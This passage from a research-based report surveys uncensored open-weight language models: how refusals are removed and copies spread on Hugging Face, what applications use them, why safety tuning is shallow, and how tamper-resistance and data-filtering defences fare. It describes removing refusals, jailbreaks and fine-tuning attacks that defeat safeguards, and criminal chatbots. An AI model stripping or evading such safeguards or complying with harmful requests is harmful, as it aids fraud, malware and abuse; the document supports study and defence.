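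Many of these refusals may come from outside the models' weights. The same policy code accompanied 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, which suggests to Weidener and colleagues that the refusals come from the company's service rather than the model's reasoning about each case. Changing the instructions that preceded the requests barely affected the refusal rates of Anthropic's models, but shifted those of the other models tested by 27 to 87 percentage points. Closed services thus now use something like the separate layer Hartford wanted, but the provider controls it.

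Downloaded weights do not include a service's filters. In its December 2026 index, Artificial Analysis therefore tests closed models through their owners' services but runs open-weight models locally without those filters, as a person intent on misuse could. The score combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and counts the refusals more heavily.

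## How modified models spread and what they are used for

In 2023, people who ran uncensored models at home often used files made by someone other than the person who had removed the refusals. Volunteers quantized the released weights and uploaded the smaller copies to Hugging Face under their own accounts. According to Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), one volunteer made many of the most popular copies of both ordinary and uncensored models. That volunteer later became less active, but in September 2025 the account was still among the 20 with the most downloads of uncensored models.

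Others have since turned this work into partly automated services. Typically, one person now releases a modified model, others compress and re-upload it, and programmers build applications on the compressed version.

### Makers and re-uploaders

The security company 10a Labs (2026) traced this chain from January 2024 to early March 2026 in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. Its researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything 15 prolific accounts had published. They found 17,727 candidate repositories (pages that hold the files of a model or dataset) and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort them.

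| GPT-5's classification | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Original uncensored models | 3,471 |
| Compressed copies | 8,164 |
| Merged models | 547 |
| Harmful datasets | 178 |
| Irrelevant search results | 5,367 |

No person checked a sample of GPT-5's decisions, so the error rate is unknown. Originals can be hard to tell from copies because many uploaders describe their files poorly. However, a modest number of mistakes would not change the main ratio much. The totals give 2.4 compressed copies per original, and if 5% of the supposed originals were really copies, the ratio would be 2.5.

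Some models are copied far more than others. One account's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies by other people, an average of more than nine each. The remaining originals averaged about two copies each.

At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Few of these makers also compressed models. Copying was much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52% of the copies. One of the three takes requests from the public and has handled about 3,000 discussions. Another selected models whose descriptions contained words associated with uncensoring. Uncensored models were a small part of the third account's collection of more than 26,000. 10a Labs saw no sign that makers and re-uploaders coordinated, which was unnecessary because the makers' files were public.

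In late 2025, a programmer released a free tool that automated the removal of refusals. Makers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months, and published about 338 a month afterwards. Chinese models were the base for 1% of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 and for roughly half from the spring of 2025, mostly because of Alibaba's Qwen. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide availability, not to a preference for Chinese models among makers.

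### Why nobody can recall a released model

A compressed copy is a complete model, so it keeps working if the original disappears. It also behaves much like the original. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) found that compressed uncensored models answered 68% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 72% for their uncompressed versions.

Deleting the maker's page removes only one of several sources for a model. Suppose moderators have a 90% chance of finding and deleting each uncensored repository, independent of the others. A model with an original and two copies would vanish from the site 73% of the time (0.9³), compared with 35% for a model with an original and nine copies (0.9¹⁰).

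Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face and found 3,826 of them (33%) on at least one of five other hosting platforms. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also upload it under another name.

After 10a Labs collected its data, one of the three large copying accounts disappeared from Hugging Face, along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs says the models persist elsewhere, which is likely, but does not report how many of the 936 are still available.

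10a Labs also argues that copying is the most concentrated stage of the supply chain, so changes at a few accounts would affect more of the supply than action against the makers. That is probably true for a while, but these accounts have no secret or scarce resource and dominate because they are convenient. Hugging Face offers an online service that compresses models, and other people made up the shortfall when the best-known volunteer of 2023 slowed down.

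### Why the counts differ

Lin and colleagues tried to find uncensored models whose descriptions don't say so. They collected 17,104 models, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and built a graph linking models to the ones they were made from, by fine-tuning, merging or compression, and to the datasets they were trained on. They then trained a neural network to classify each model using its description and information about its neighbours in the graph. If a model's page didn't mention safeguards but listed an uncensored parent and a dataset full of harmful answers, the network could still classify it as uncensored.

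The network learned from 1,218 models labelled as uncensored and the same number labelled as having safeguards. In tests on labelled models held back from training, about 99% of those it classified as uncensored had that label. But the labels came from the developers' own descriptions, so Lin and colleagues also tested some models directly. They put 55 harmful requests to 84 supposedly uncensored models and judged all 84 to be uncensored. On average, these models answered 69% of the requests, compared with 23% for 22 models with safeguards.

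A "confirmed" model may therefore still refuse many requests. Lin and colleagues chose the 84 by drawing equal numbers of models made by each of four methods and adding the models these were made from, so the 84 are not a simple random sample of the full list, three-quarters of which is compressed copies.

Lin and colleagues differ from 10a Labs mainly in their definition, which covers any model without proper safeguards, including base models that never had any. The most downloaded model on their list, with almost 20 million downloads, is the base version of Mistral 7B, which nobody had modified to remove refusals. That model, two others from Mistral AI and four older ones from EleutherAI account for about 40% of all downloads on the list. The total is therefore a better measure of how many people use ordinary open-weight models than of demand for uncensored ones.

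Sokhansanj used a simpler method, searching Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored", "unfiltered" and "roleplay" and keeping the models that generate text. This can miss altered models whose names don't suggest the change and include role-play models whose safeguards are unaltered.

| | 10a Labs | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data | March 2026 | July 2025 | September 2025 |
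| What counts | Deliberately altered models, their copies and merges, and harmful datasets | Models without proper safeguards, altered or not | Models whose pages contain certain words |
| Repositories | 12,360 | 11,598 | 8,608 |
| Compressed copies | 66% | 75% | At least 54% in the GGUF format |
| Models tested directly | None | 84 | 20 |

The three collections overlap, so adding them together would count many models more than once. All three consist largely of copies, so there are considerably fewer distinct uncensored models than the totals suggest. Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were only about 0.4% of the more than 2 million on Hugging Face at the time. Together they had 43.1 million recorded downloads, not much more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

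Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a model. Hugging Face does not publish how many different people download each one, and someone who starts a fresh rented server may download the same file again. Sokhansanj's estimate that compressed models received only 10% of downloads is almost certainly too low, so it is weak evidence that few people use them. The study inferred compression from labels and treated many unlabelled models as uncompressed. The largest account in the study, which 10a Labs identifies as a producer of compressed copies, alone received 21.5% of all recorded downloads.

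### How readily the models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones with 50 requests. An early version of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, released in September 2025, reported that the modified models complied with 74.1% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 18.8%. The peer-reviewed version from October gives 80.0% and 19.2%. These figures cover only the models tested, and nobody has measured the rate for all 8,608 repositories.

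GPT-5 judged whether the models had complied, and its verdicts matched Sokhansanj's own on 99.7% of a sample of 300 answers. Model size made no consistent difference, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as models several times larger. Modified models gave nonsense or failed to answer about 3% of the time, so the alterations had not broken them.

The 80% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because some of the 50 requests were for things that Chinese rules prohibit but many other countries allow, such as a poem praising Tibetan independence. Partial answers also counted as compliance. On requests for plainly harmful instructions, however, average compliance rose from almost zero to more than 75%. The test did not establish whether the instructions would have worked.

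### From files to applications

Ollama, a free program first released in July 2023, lets people download and run a language model by typing its name, so they don't have to choose among thousands of files. The name refers to an entry in Ollama's registry, an online catalogue of ready-to-run models. Programmers can also build applications on Ollama, and need only tell users to install it and download a particular model.

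10a Labs searched GitHub for applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model, and found 1,643 after sorting the results with GPT-5. Ollama appeared in the instructions of 43% of them, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. One family of uncensored models powered 30%, mainly because Ollama's registry offered it by default.

The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. Rapid growth began in mid-2025, months before the new tool increased the supply of uncensored models. 10a Labs concludes that ease of use limits the spread of applications more than the number of models does. The timing supports this, although better base models and a general rise in hobby programming could also explain the growth.

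Businesses use the same channels. One company that sells access to AI models commissioned a hobbyist developer to make an uncensored model. Volunteers then published 73 copies, and 77 projects on GitHub used either the model or the company's service. At least one of those projects imitated a criminal chatbot from 2023.

### What people use them for

General chatbots are the largest group in 10a Labs' collection, at 37%. Cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs make up 16% each. Another 92 applications offer sexual role-play or stories, and nine are specifically for generating malware.

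GPT-5 classed 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers had designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous, because they could serve both legitimate and harmful ends. It classed none as harmless, so a program that summarises documents with an uncensored model counts as ambiguous at best. No person checked the classifications of the applications or the models.

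Lin and colleagues studied a smaller set of projects and found less malicious use. Two security specialists examined GitHub projects by hand and agreed on 229 that used uncensored models. Most were programs for running a chatbot on one's own computer for benign purposes, and only 14, or 6%, were malicious. Some of the difference must come from how the projects were found. Lin and colleagues searched for model names, whereas 10a Labs also searched for words describing applications, which may have turned up more projects that advertised a criminal purpose. The 10a Labs collection is also more recent.

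The "malicious" label covers sexual role-play and storytelling, which Lin and colleagues treat as cybercrime, although fiction of that kind is lawful for adults in many countries. All 14 of those projects offered role-play or storytelling. Lin and colleagues also confirmed 52 services on commercial websites that used uncensored models, and put 43 in malicious categories. Sexual role-play was the most common offering, found in 37 services, while only 10 helped with hacking or malicious code.

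Some role-play involves serious crime. One of the websites, with more than 14,000 active users, hosted scenarios describing child sexual abuse, according to press reports based on hacked data. The service prohibited these scenarios and began removing them, but some users disguised new ones to get past the rules. The service had also renamed its models, which hid from customers that they were free uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid for the service, which is a minimum count of its customers.

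Modified models have lawful uses, but these are hard to count. Lin and colleagues list 390 models whose descriptions mention medical advice or anatomy, and 413 whose descriptions mention offensive cybersecurity, which includes authorised testing of a company's own defences. The student defenders in Campbell's study would have had an obvious reason to use such a model.

### Criminal chatbots

In 2023 sellers on criminal forums began advertising chatbots that would write fraudulent emails and malicious code. Some sellers said their chatbots ran on GPT-J, the 2021 model that Databricks used for its first Dolly. GPT-J had no safety tuning, so sellers had no refusals to remove. These claims come from advertisements, and sellers of illegal services have little reason to describe their products honestly.

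An earlier study by some of the same researchers examined 212 malicious services built on language models. The services generated phishing emails, fake websites and code that exploits security flaws. The researchers identified eight underlying models. Some services relied on uncensored models, while others did not need an altered model because they used jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards.

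For the later study, Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums for the names of uncensored models and, after checking the results by hand, found 32 relevant listings. Twenty promoted applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for the chatbots on sale. This is direct evidence that people on criminal forums recommend uncensored models to each other, but the listings are few and do not show what anyone went on to do.

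### What is known about actual harm

The three studies measured which models people can download, how those models respond to test requests, and what developers say their applications are for, but none counted victims. Each measure is closer to harm than the one before, but even an application built for fraud may have no users. The 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found averaged about seven stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks.

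Evidence of how modified models are used is scarce, partly because they run on private computers where their developers can't monitor them. WNYC described the evidence as anecdotal. Several users on X said they had made pornography with altered models, and someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. The only source for the second claim is the anonymous person who made it.

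Demonstrations have influenced politicians more than records of use have. In late April 2026, a US counterterrorism research centre showed altered models to members of the House of Representatives. One of them, Andy Ogles, afterwards said such software was readily available on "kind of the black market". As WYSU (2026) pointed out, people can download the models and the tools for making them from Hugging Face and GitHub, which are not black markets. The demonstration was good evidence of what the models could produce and how easily people could get them, but not that anyone had used one to hurt people.

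The lack of recorded cases is weak reassurance, since successful private misuse would often leave no trace of the model involved. Websites that run uncensored models for their customers, however, keep records that a hack or a court order can expose, which is how the child abuse scenarios came to light. Even in a proven case, it would be unclear how much the model had added to what the offender could have found elsewhere, known as the marginal risk.

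### What hosting platforms forbid and enforce

According to Lin and colleagues, uploading uncensored models violates Hugging Face's content policy, but the company does not screen for them and acts only on user reports. They found that 1,916 of the models on their list, or 16.5%, were labeled as not for all audiences, which warns visitors but leaves the files in place. Hugging Face has tolerated thousands of these models, as it did Hartford's in 2023.

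Stricter screening would require a definition of which models to screen out, and the three studies disagree on that definition. A rule against models that answer harmful requests would cover Mistral 7B and many other base models that researchers use. Banning only models whose safeguards were deliberately removed would exempt them, but moderators would have to work out what an uploader had done, and uploaders could stop advertising it. Lin and colleagues recommend that platforms actively look for uncensored models and that companies renting out computing power check the data their customers train on.

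Sokhansanj notes that the Chinese government regulates access to uncensored models on ModelScope, a Chinese hosting platform, but Lin and colleagues found 1,670 of the models in their study there. They reported their findings to Hugging Face and the five other platforms, and two of the smaller ones, OpenCSG and WiseModel, promised improvements.

Companies that run models for customers are more selective than hosting platforms. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large service that sells access to models from many providers. Such a company pays to generate every answer and can be held responsible for what it sells, whereas a hosting platform only stores files that others upload.

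Licences have restrained commercial services even less than platform rules have. Of the 98 uncensored models used by the 52 websites that Lin and colleagues studied, 25 had licences that restricted commercial use. Nearly half of the websites violated the licence of at least one of these models.

On 3 September 2026 the chip maker Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, according to Taha's *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face in $12.93 billion deal* (2026). The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026) gives a lower price because it leaves out up to $1 billion for retaining staff. According to the same article, the purchase should close in the first half of 2027 if regulators approve it. Nvidia therefore had no control over Hugging Face's rules when it announced the deal, and none of its reported commitments would change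 what people may upload.

Those commitments concern competition. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promised that developers would not have to use Nvidia's technology and that Hugging Face would support open-weight models "from every model builder", as w.media quoted him in *NVIDIA set to acquire AI town square Hugging Face* (2026). Axios asked in *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) whether Nvidia would still steer developers towards its products. Moderation may become a bigger issue if governments act. The Energy Mag reported a company's warning that restrictions on open-source AI and on models of Chinese origin could harm the business. Such restrictions could affect far more than uncensored models, although 38% of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs found have Chinese base models.

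## Whether safeguards can survive changes to the weights

Once someone has downloaded a model, neither its licence nor a hosting platform can stop them from changing it, so any remaining protection has to be in the weights. Refusals offer little protection because fine-tuning a model for harmless purposes can accidentally weaken them, and deliberate tampering overcame them in all 21 open-weight models compared in a 2026 study. Models that never learned dangerous material have resisted tampering for much longer, but researchers have tested this mainly on small models and on biological and medical text.

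### Refusals lost by accident

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how ordinary fine-tuning affects a model's refusals. They trained Llama 2 7B chat and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, GPT-3.5 Turbo on public datasets meant to make models more helpful. Before and after training, they gave the models the same 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, such as fraud and malware. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

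| Model | Harmless training data | Average score, before → after | Answers with the top score of 5, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | Alpaca | 1.05 → 1.79 | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | Dolly | 1.05 → 1.61 | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B chat | LLaVA-Instruct (requests about images) | 1.05 → 1.95 | 0% → 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 → 2.47 | 5.5% → 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 → 2.11 | 4.5% → 23.9% |

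After one pass through Alpaca's data, 53 of Llama 2's 330 answers received the worst score, up from 1. The model still avoided that score on most requests, so it had lost only part of its safety tuning. But whoever tuned it would have had no reason to expect any loss. Qi and colleagues give the example of a developer who builds a chatbot for high-school students, trusts the original model's safety and never tests the tuned version. Deliberate tampering removed most of both models' refusals at trivial cost.

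Mixing examples of refusals into the training data only partly protected the safeguards. Adding 250 of them to Alpaca's data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's share of worst-scoring answers from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000, the share was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Harmless training does not always do this much damage. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, reports that training Llama 2 7B chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but training it on school mathematics raised the rate only to 3.3%. Gemma 7B started at 1.8% and stayed below 3% after either kind of training. A developer therefore can't tell in advance how much a particular run will weaken a particular model's safeguards, and has to test the result.

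### Why safety tuning is fragile

Qi and colleagues concluded in 2023 that safety tuning makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. A model with safety tuning should answer nearly every ordinary request the same way as one without it, so the training needs to change only how the model responds to a narrow set of harmful requests. As with LIMA and LoRA, a very small change can be enough to do this, and such a change is easy to reverse.

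The 2024 paper found much of the change in the first few tokens of an answer. Llama 2 7B chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama 2 7B, which had no safety tuning, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers started each of its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety tuning could therefore achieve nearly all of its effect by making that opening likely.

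A comparison of the tuned and base models' predictions suggests that this is largely what happened. Along the course of a harmful answer, the two versions differed most on the first few tokens and much less on the later ones. The probability of a harmful answer is a product:

p(harmful answer) = p(harmful opening) × p(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Suppose both factors are 0.5 in the base model, so their product is 0.25. If safety tuning cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0005. Any later training that restores the first factor brings the whole probability back to 0.25. A dataset of helpful answers may raise the first factor without containing anything harmful, because nearly all of its answers open by doing what the user asked.

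Qi and colleagues also explained why ordinary safety training affects only the opening of a response. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation for the reward model to penalise.

As a remedy, they trained Llama 2 7B chat on 256 artificial examples, many of which began as a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal. The model became far better at abandoning a harmful answer partway through, and its win rate against text-davinci-003 on ordinary requests fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. It also lost less safety when the researchers tuned it on harmless data, but deliberate tampering still worked. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training schedule that extends the effect further into the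 answer. Between the 20th and the 100th token, it suppressed unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Such deeper safeguards are still not necessarily permanent, because further training can change a model's predictions for the 50th token as well as for the first.

Another remedy from the 2024 paper limits how far fine-tuning can move the model's predictions for the first five tokens. Training Llama 2 to summarise conversations raised the rate of harmful answers to 23.4% without the limit and 3.2% with it, and the limit made the summaries only slightly worse. A company that sells fine-tuning could impose such a limit on its customers, but someone who has the weights can train without it.

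Another explanation is that safety training leaves a model's knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) opens with a 2023 passage by Jain and colleagues, who called what fine-tuning typically adds a "wrapper" over capabilities that remain underneath. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, uses the same word for safety tuning. On this account, tampering only has to make a model use facts it already contains, rather than teach it those facts, which would take a great deal of text. Even safety training that reached every token of every answer would still leave that knowledge for a tamperer to recover.

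### Training against simulated tampering

One kind of defence prepares the model for tampering in advance. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, called their method TAR, for tampering attack resistance. It starts with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard. A program makes a copy, briefly fine-tunes the copy as someone trying to undo the safeguard would, and measures how safe the altered copy is. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same tampering would leave a safer model, and repeats the process hundreds of times. The training program looks for the weights θ that make this quantity as small as possible:

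λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the weights after simulated tampering, and E is the average over the simulated attacks. L_TR is a loss that is low if the tampered model is still safe. L_retain is low if the untampered model keeps its general abilities, and it combines the usual next-token loss on harmless text with a penalty for changing the model's internal calculations on that text. The two λs set the balance between these losses.

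The first term is awkward to minimise because attack(θ) is the product of many training steps, and working out exactly how it depends on the starting weights would mean tracing the calculation back through every step. Tamirisa and colleagues avoided this by treating each simulated attack as a fixed shift, so that attack(θ) = θ + shift. The program can then compute the gradient at the tampered weights and apply it directly to the original ones.

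The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier method had tried to maximise the attacker's training loss. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the loss rose sharply for the first few steps of tampering and then fell again, so the defence only delayed the attacker briefly. Training the tampered model to be uncertain worked better. In this version, L_TR was lowest when the model spread its probability evenly over many tokens on dangerous subjects, and the simulated attacks failed throughout.

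The TAR tests used Llama 3 8B and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to weapons or hacking but is not itself hazardous. Guessing gives a score of 25%. The figures after tampering are averages over 24 to 26 attacks.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before tampering | TAR after tampering | Best other defence after tampering | MMLU, other subjects: no defence → TAR |
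|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

The other defences suppressed the knowledge until someone tampered with the model, then most of it came back. TAR kept scores close to guessing, but it lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. That is a large loss for a developer whose users can switch to an undefended model of the same size.

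TAR was much worse at protecting refusals than at suppressing knowledge. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary Llama 3 8B. TAR also lowered the model's MT-Bench conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3. Tamirisa and colleagues found that protection varied when the tampering differed from what they had simulated. They expected to patch such gaps as they found them, but a developer can't patch copies that people have already downloaded.

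Later tests were less favourable. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their experiments, partly because earlier research had found it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

### What TamperBench found

Part of the disagreement came from the tests, because the developers of each defence chose their own attacks and measures. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found that developers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, while outside testers found that the best methods withstood several hundred.

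In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) subjected 21 open-weight models to the same nine kinds of tampering, some of which used only harmless data. The models came from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and included five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. For each combination of model and tampering, the researchers tried 40 variations and kept the most harmful result.

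An automated judge called StrongREJECT scored the tampered models' answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that complied with a harmful request and were specific and convincing. Hossain and colleagues counted a result only if the model had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro. Without that limit, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%, and a model that weakened might comply with every request but give answers of little use.

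All 21 models reached a worst-case score above 0.74, and the undefended ones with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The score averages the quality of harmful answers, so 0.74 does not mean that a model complied with 74% of requests. Nobody checked whether the instructions in those answers would work. For comparison, Mistral 7B Instruct, which already refused little, scored 0.64 before any tampering. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised the models' scores, which confirms the 2023 finding on newer models.

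The released TAR model's worst score was 0.12 lower than that of the undefended Llama 3 8B. But before any tampering, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Eight points of that gap came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. To check that the released models were representative, Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models themselves. TAR lowered the average score under malicious tampering from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four other defences made almost no difference to the two models that began with safety tuning, and the remaining two badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities without protecting them.

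Some defences worked against a much weaker form of tampering after the researchers adjusted them for it. One cut the score for Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could help people who weaken a model by accident, or who train on data with a few unnoticed harmful examples. They offer little protection against someone who continues training, since scores with the same adjusted defences still ended above 0.8 under full-strength tampering.

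These results are strong evidence that current methods of training models to refuse don't survive persistent tampering, at least in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Larger models seem no safer. In preliminary tests, Qwen3-32B reached 0.88 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93. *TamperTest*, another benchmark, measures safety and ability throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after, so it should show how quickly a safeguard fails as well as whether it does. TamperBench did not test models that lack dangerous knowledge, for which refusals matter less.

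### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, tried to produce such models by filtering the text used in the original training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. In the strictest version, they discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Many of these must have been harmless, since the list included words such as "pathogen". In a milder version, they used a small language model to review the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as safe. Filtering with this extra review took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

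The researchers measured what the models knew with WMDP's biology questions, but always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%. They therefore set aside questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the models without showing them the choices together. On that second test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They performed as well as an unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

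The researchers then fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after the original training. Fine-tuning on harmless text brought back none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly defeated circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous subjects. The "wrapper" explanation predicts these results, because tampering can quickly revive suppressed knowledge, whereas a filtered model has to learn the subject from the beginning.

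Teaching it is still possible, and the computing is cheap. The fine-tuning used less than a thousandth as many tokens as the original training, and *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the cost at about $200. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra money. They expected good training text to be the greater obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and questions had cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. That obstacle would last only until someone shared a suitable collection, which others could then use for free.

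### When the prompt supplies the missing information

A simpler weakness of filtering is that a model can still use facts it never learned if they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models answered well when they had the abstract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* makes the same point about models that can search online, which may find the material that their developers left out.

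O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find a document through a search tool could read it without the model's help. That is a good answer when the document states the dangerous fact plainly, but it is less reassuring when the reader lacks the training to understand the document or combine it with others, because language models are good at helping with both.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the text in its prompt. The combination also resisted some other attacks better than either defence alone. But none of the defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information. They also tried training models on deliberately false biology, hoping that false beliefs would be harder to correct than gaps in knowledge would be to fill. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the test,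 perhaps because even false text made the subject more familiar.

A model's ability to use supplied information can be an advantage for a closed service, because the company could keep dangerous facts out of the weights and give vetted scientists access to them in a separate database. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control who supplies information to it or what they supply.

### What filtering does not cover

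Filtering seems to work much better against some harms than others. Two other groups had trained models on data with toxic and generally harmful text removed, and found that these models were sometimes easier to attack than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from one of those groups and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that some harms depend on knowledge and others on inclination. An exact scientific fact appears in few documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't easily work it out. Insulting people or agreeing to a harmful request requires no rare fact, so a little training can make almost any model do it.

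If they are right, filtering will not prevent most of the uses people have found for uncensored models. A model needs only ordinary English and some knowledge of how people write to produce a scam email or sexual role-play. Filtering defends against the rarer and potentially much worse cases in which the user needs the model to supply expert knowledge.

It is also unclear how well filtering works in large models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) studied how resistance changes with size, using medical text as a harmless substitute and models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, recovering the missing ability took 13 times as much training text after filtering out individual tokens as it did after RMU, a leading method for suppressing knowledge in a finished model. Filtering out whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, made models only 1.5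 times as resistant as RMU did, a far smaller advantage than O'Brien and colleagues had reported. The two studies' figures don't contradict each other, because the studies used different subjects, measures and rival defences, but they show that the advantage depends on such choices.

Filtering's lead over RMU grew as models got larger, but larger models needed less text, relative to their original training compute, to relearn the missing material. If that continues, a filtered model with hundreds of billions of parameters could be easier to restore, for its size, than the small models studied so far. The models in this study were smaller than those of O'Brien and colleagues, which were themselves weaker than other open-weight models of similar size. Several leading developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but as of August 2025 none had published precise details of what they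 removed or how they checked that it worked.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists some of what remains unknown about filtering training data. Larger models learn more from each example, so a few documents that get past a filter might teach them things a small model would not learn. Filters must also work in many languages, and models might infer dangerous facts from harmless ones. Cybersecurity may be the hardest subject to filter, because breaking into a system and defending it require largely the same knowledge.

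## Whether releasing weights adds risk, and what governments decided

In March 2023, Taori and colleagues at Stanford acknowledged that publishing their recipe for Alpaca would help more people, including malicious ones, build models that could cause harm. But they argued that once the recipe was public, releasing the data, training code and weights would add "minimal further risk", because the procedure was so simple to repeat.

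This argument is about marginal risk, which is how much more harm to expect if a model is released than if it isn't, given what people can already get. It holds up well for people with some technical skill, because anyone who could run the training code could rebuild Alpaca for less than $600. Withholding the weights would barely have delayed them.

However, most people who use modified models download a copy that someone else made rather than training their own. Releasing finished weights makes them available to people who would never follow a training recipe. If some of those people mean harm, the release adds more risk than Taori and colleagues allowed for.

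The recipe also needed a strong base model. Most of what Alpaca could do, good or bad, came from Meta's LLaMA-7B, whose original training took thousands of times as much computing as Stanford's fine-tuning. The recipe's simplicity is therefore no reason for or against releasing a base model that few others could produce.

The argument also becomes weaker when developers repeat it. Each release adds to what people can already get, so the next model is compared with a more capable baseline. If each of ten releases raised the number of successful frauds by 3%, every developer could call its own addition small, but together they would raise the number by 34%.

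Taori and colleagues were more cautious with their public demonstration of Alpaca than with the recipe. They filtered its output and added a hidden statistical mark so that others could detect text from the model. They later shut the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters. They could not withdraw the recipe because other people had already copied it.

### Measuring marginal risk: the example of phishing

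In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned marginal risk into a six-step method, based on how security specialists analyse threats to computer systems. They illustrate it with spear phishing, which uses emails tailored to their recipients.

The analyst first describes the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. Suppose a small gang wants to send emails that trick employees into paying false invoices. The analyst then establishes the risk without open-weight models. The gang can write the emails by hand, or give a closed chatbot an innocent-sounding reason for wanting them. Third, the analyst lists existing defences, such as spam filters and rules that require a second person to approve payments.

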